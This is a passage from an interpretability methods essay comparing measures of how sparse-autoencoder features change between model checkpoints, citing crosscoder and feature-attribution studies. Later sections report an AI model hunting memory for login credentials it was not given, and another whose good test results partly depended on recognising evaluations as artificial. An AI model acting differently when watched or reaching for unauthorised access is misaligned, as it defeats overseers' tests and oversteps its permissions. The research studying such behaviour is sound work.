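A feature can change a lot without affecting the answer. The alternative is to weight each feature by what happens when it is removed. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, did this for grammar, using sentence openings with one right and one wrong continuation. After "The farmer", for example, "is" is right and "are" is wrong. Their measure of error is

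m = log p(wrong) − log p(right)

and the indirect effect of feature i is the increase in m when its activation is set to zero:

IE_i = m(without feature i) − m

Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1, so m is −2.08. If removing a feature for singular nouns changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, m rises to −0.69 and the feature's effect is 1.39. Adding the effects of all the features in a category gives the weighted sum S_c = Σ IE_i, which a researcher can compare between the two models.

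Removing all 16,384 features of a dictionary one at a time would take 16,384 runs for each prompt. Bayazit and colleagues instead estimated the effects from gradients, which show how m responds to a small change in each activation. They averaged the gradient over several points between zero and the feature's actual activation. To compare two checkpoints of a model, they used the relative indirect effect:

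RelIE_i = |IE_i^B| / (|IE_i^A| + |IE_i^B|)

RelIE has the same form as a comparison of direction lengths, but it uses effects instead of lengths. To check it, the researchers removed the ten most important features for each task one by one. In one comparison of early checkpoints of Pythia-1B, RelIE had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the results of these removals, while direction lengths had a correlation of 0.32. Direction lengths did slightly better for a few checkpoints of OLMo-1B.

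The Pythia results also show that new features need not mean new abilities. Accuracy on the grammar tasks rose from about 50 percent to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed level until 286 billion. But among the 100 features with the largest effects, many mattered almost only at 4 billion tokens and others almost only at 286 billion. The model had replaced many of the features it used for grammar without getting noticeably better at it. A signed sum of effects could show that these gains and losses offset each other, but a count of the features specific to the later checkpoint would not.

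A feature's effect depends on the task, so a feature with no effect on grammar may be essential for arithmetic. Feature effects also cover only what the dictionary captures. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced the activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the prediction loss rose by 0.54 for the 286-billion-token checkpoint and by 0.03 for the 1-billion-token one. A sum over features could therefore miss more of what the later checkpoint does than of what the earlier one does.

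### Whether activations can stand in for effects

Most studies choose features by how their activations vary with a behaviour, because activations are easier to collect than effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether discovery scores of this kind predict the effect of intervening on a feature. They used public dictionaries for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers.

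In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although it altered the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, but those results show the same pattern.

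They explain the problem with a simple case. Suppose two features always have the same activation, and only the second affects the answer. Both correlate perfectly with the answer, so no amount of data on activations can distinguish them, but steering with the first does nothing. In general, ordinary prompts vary the activations along only some directions, and an intervention may push them along others. Their alternative score is the average first-order effect of the intervention:

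α = average of e · ∇F

Here e is the change the intervention makes to the activations, and ∇F is the gradient of the output F, which is the log-probability of the answer. Removing feature i makes e equal to −z_i d_i at each token.

They compared α with predictions from a linear probe, which estimates from natural prompts how the output varies with a feature. Among removals that had any effect, α predicted the right direction in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35 percent. The probe was at a disadvantage because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change for features that are never active there, which they counted as wrong. But it also exaggerated the effects of steering. For features with large probe coefficients, the typical response to a small steering step was less than 1 percent of what the coefficient implied.

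In 28 comparisons across the four models, α identified the feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, the discovery score 3 times and the probe coefficient once. Sets of up to ten features chosen by α also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation. This is partly expected, because choosing by α means choosing features by their estimated effect.

Guo and colleagues studied single models, so they did not test whether a change in activation between two models predicts a change in behaviour. Their argument still applies to a sum weighted by activation, because two features that are always active together would get similar weights even if only one affects behaviour. Gradients also have limits. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the actual effect usually differed from α by more than half.

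### When effects do not add up

An effect-weighted sum can solve the problem of feature splitting. Suppose one feature represents a concept and has an effect of 1.0. If another dictionary splits it into four features with an effect of 0.25 each, the count rises from 1 to 4, but the sum stays at 1.0.

That works if the effects add up, but they do not always. In the next table, a model refuses a request whenever its total signal for harm is at least 0.5, and the effect of a removal is the fraction of refusals it stops.

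| How the model's dictionary represents harm | Effect of removing one feature | Sum of single effects | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature with signal 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four features with signal 1.0, each active on a different quarter of requests | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Four features with signal 0.25, always active together | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two features with signal 0.3, always active together | 1 | 2 | 1 |

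In the third row, removing one feature leaves a signal of 0.75, so the model still refuses and every feature appears to have no effect. In the fourth, removing either feature leaves 0.3, so the model stops refusing and each feature is credited with all of the same refusals. The sum of the individual effects is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the dictionary, although the features together always have an effect of 1.

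Real features can behave in even less regular ways, which a single weight for each feature cannot describe. Anthropic studied an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview as it searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Steering away from a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model try ordinary methods instead. Steering towards the feature also reduced the search, because the model more often refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a feature increased the bad behaviour, while stronger steering suppressed it.

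One remedy is to remove the whole category at once, which gives the last column of the table and takes only one run per prompt. Another is to calculate each feature's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be removed. These values always add up to the joint effect, so the four features in the third row would get 0.25 each. But 19 safety features can be removed in about 10¹⁷ orders, so a researcher would have to use a random sample of orders.

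### The share of a behavioural gap

Instead of removing features from the fine-tuned model, a researcher can add them to the original one and check how much closer its output gets. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) ), summed over all tokens t

If p_A and p_B are the two models' predictions, and p_A+S is model A's prediction after adding the feature set S, the share of the gap that S closes is

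R(S) = 1 − KL(p_B ‖ p_A+S) / KL(p_B ‖ p_A)

Suppose an answer can open in only two ways, and model B opens with a refusal 90 percent of the time and model A 20 percent of the time. The divergence is 1.15. If adding some features raises A's refusal rate to 60 percent, the divergence falls to 0.23, so R is 80 percent. But the refusal rate has closed only 57 percent of the gap between the models, so R is not the share of the difference in behaviour that the features reproduce.

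A single feature can have a large share of the gap at one token. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Jacob and Santiago trained a dictionary on the differences between the activations of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found a token in a refusal where the models' predictions differed a lot, then calculated how quickly each feature would reduce the divergence:

attribution of feature i = ∂KL/∂λ, when λ d_i is added to the base model's activations

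Steering with the feature that had the most negative value halved the divergence at that token. The base model then assigned a probability of 0.9 to "you", the chat model's word. This result comes from one context in a two-week project, and the researchers describe their findings as preliminary.

The group that trained the Gemma 2 2B crosscoders measured the share over many tokens, using a dictionary of the same kind. They passed modified base activations through the chat model's later layers and compared the result with the chat model's normal output. The difference dictionary's reconstruction closed 88 percent of the gap, and a version with only 2,304 features closed 82 percent. A count of features would depend far more on the dictionary's size than this share does.

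The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60 percent of the KL gap. Its error, the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, also closed 60 percent. These shares total 120 percent, so KL shares do not add either. Because the error closed as much of the gap as the reconstruction did, a list of crosscoder features can leave out much of what distinguishes two models.

The KL share avoids the problem of splitting because it tests the whole set of features together. But it treats every change in output alike. Chat training changes the format of almost every answer, so a few formatting features could close a large part of the gap without any change in ability. Measuring R only on relevant prompts, such as requests for dangerous information, would make it more informative.

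### Comparing a category with random sets

None of these sums shows whether a category changed more than the rest of the dictionary. Geneticists have a suitable test in Newton, Quintana and colleagues (2007), in *Random-Set Methods Identify Distinct Aspects of the Enrichment Signal in Gene-Set Analysis*. Let s_i be any measure of how much feature i changed, and let the category have m of the dictionary's M features. The test compares the category's average, s̄_c, with the averages of random sets of m features:

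Z = (s̄_c − μ) / σ

σ² = (v/m) × (M − m)/(M − 1)

where μ and v are the mean and variance of s_i over the whole dictionary. If s_i is 1 for features on a list and 0 for the rest, Z is almost the same as the over-representation test. With other scores, the test also uses the size of each change.

For example, suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features with an average change of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its 100 safety features have an average change of 0.25. Then σ is 0.050 and Z is 3.0. A Z at least that far from zero would occur by chance about once in 400 comparisons.

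Newton and colleagues also deal with a problem much like feature splitting. Their instrument often measured one gene with several probes, so a category could look strongly affected because it contained the same gene several times. If the m features represent only k separate concepts, their correction is

Z_adjusted = Z × √( k(M − m) / (m(M − k)) )

In a study of 31 tumours, one immune category had 48 probes for only 12 genes, and the correction halved its Z from 7.7 to 3.8. If the 100 safety features were 25 concepts, each split into four features, their Z would fall from 3.0 to 1.5 and would no longer be significant. Applying the correction to features requires an estimate of k, which is hard to get when nobody knows the true number of concepts.

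Averages and lists detect different kinds of change. The tumour study compared gene activity with the activity of a virus gene. A broad immune category with 1,494 probes had an extreme score by the average but a much less extreme one by the list of the most affected probes, because many of its genes had changed a little. Newton and colleagues found that neither method is always better.

Boughorbel and colleagues could also have analysed SimPO by labelling all 114,688 features of their direct crosscoder between the instruction-tuned and SimPO models. This would cost about $23 at the rate Paulo and colleagues reported. A random-set test could then show whether safety features were, on average, more strongly shifted towards the SimPO model than other features. Both models would share a dictionary, and hundreds of small changes could together produce a clear result. The test would still depend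 on the labels and categories, and it treats features as the sample, which Goeman and Bühlmann criticise.

### Counting responses instead of features

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use features to find differences but measure the differences in text. They feed the responses of all the models they compare to one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has a dictionary of 65,536 features. For each feature, they calculate the share of responses that activate it and take the difference between models. A language model summarises the 200 largest differences as at most ten hypotheses, such as "asks clarifying questions". Another language model then judges every response for each property P, and the result is

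D(P) = (share of B's responses with P) − (share of A's responses with P)

In a comparison with nine other leading models of the time on 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. The method also found a difference that few people would have thought to test. LLaVA-Next, a model fine-tuned to handle images, inserted stray words such as "nobody" into its answers 8.6 points more often than the model it was based on. Directly asking language models to propose the differences cost two to eight times as much and generally found smaller ones.

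The final number hardly depends on the dictionary. If "asks clarifying questions" were split into four features, the share of responses containing clarifying questions would be the same. The method doesn't need the models' own activations, so it works for models that outsiders can use but not inspect. It is also easier to account for chance. With 1,000 responses per model, the standard error of a difference is at most 2.2 percentage points, so a 20-point difference is far more than noise. But the judge read the same responses that the hypotheses came from, which probably exaggerates the largest differences somewhat. Using a new set of prompts would avoid this.

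This method can still miss differences that the dictionary's labelled features don't cover. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 features, possibly because the company that released the dictionary had removed many harmful ones. A change in how models discuss weapons might therefore never become a hypothesis. The judge can also be wrong, with the same consequences as a mistaken feature label. The method tests only what models do on the chosen prompts, so it measures propensity rather than capability.

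### From features to behavioural tests

Researchers can also use features only to suggest what to test, as in the screen-and-verify workflow. They then report the difference between two rates of behaviour, r_B − r_A, which they calculate without using features.

In a small example from Jacob and Santiago, one feature seemed to discourage the word "concerns". They tested this on a hybrid of the base and chat models. The hybrid completed a greeting with "or concerns" in 42 percent of 1,000 runs, and in 2 percent when the feature was added.

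For a safety report, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of the model and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final one. On each of several sets of prompts, they ranked features by the increase in average activation per token, a quantity similar to the weights in an activation-weighted sum. They did not add the features up by category.

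Adding up the feature differences would have been misleading, as the rankings show. On a test about financial crime, the feature with the largest increase was labelled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". On ordinary chat questions, most of the top ten features concerned the format of a conversation, such as the colon after "Human". But on several tests of misaligned behaviour, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content ranked near the top, which suggested that the model increasingly recognised such scenarios as artificial.

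The researchers then suppressed these features, along with other directions related to fiction and testing, on 100 prompts designed to tempt the model into misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally misbehaved on none of them. Suppressing some of the directions made it misbehave in up to 8 or 9 percent of cases, though for most directions the rate was 5 percent or less. Suppressing ten random features produced no misconduct. The model's good results therefore depended partly on recognising the tests. The researchers needed only a few features and a behavioural experiment to find this.

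For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and recorded each feature's highest activation in transcripts from training. It flagged transcripts where this exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. A language model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting groups, such as those where Mythos Preview was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying ones. Both reports thus aggregate over text (tokens in one, transcripts in the other) rather than over features.

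Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 also describes features as practical tools for investigating behaviour. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, by Der, Kamath and Thompson, describes a typical investigation, in which researchers start with transcripts of worrying behaviour and look for important active features in them.

The Mythos Preview report also contains direct evidence against using activation changes to measure behaviour. Anthropic found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activation shifted during the later stages of training and how strongly the feature affected behaviour. A feature's effect also often changed during training, which contradicts the assumption behind an activation-weighted sum that a given amount of activation has the same effect in both models.

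### The measures compared

The table shows which of the seven premises each measure needs. "Partly" means the measure weakens the premise or replaces it with an easier one to check, such as the accuracy of a judge who reads whole responses. Every measure requires ruling out chance, which is much easier with a thousand responses than with a few training runs. The last two measures need the fewest premises, but they can only detect changes that appear on the chosen prompts.

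| Measure | 1. Exceeds chance | 2. Belongs to one model | 3. Each feature is one unit | 4. Independent of dictionary | 5. Labels are right | 6. Categories are apt | 7. More features mean more capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature count or share | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Activation-weighted sum by category | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Effect-weighted sum by category | yes | no | partly | partly | yes | yes | partly |
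| Share of the KL gap closed by a category | yes | no | no | partly | yes | yes | partly |
| Category average against random sets | partly | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Share of responses with a property | yes | no | no | no | partly | partly | partly |
| Direct behavioural test | yes | no | no | no | no | partly | no |
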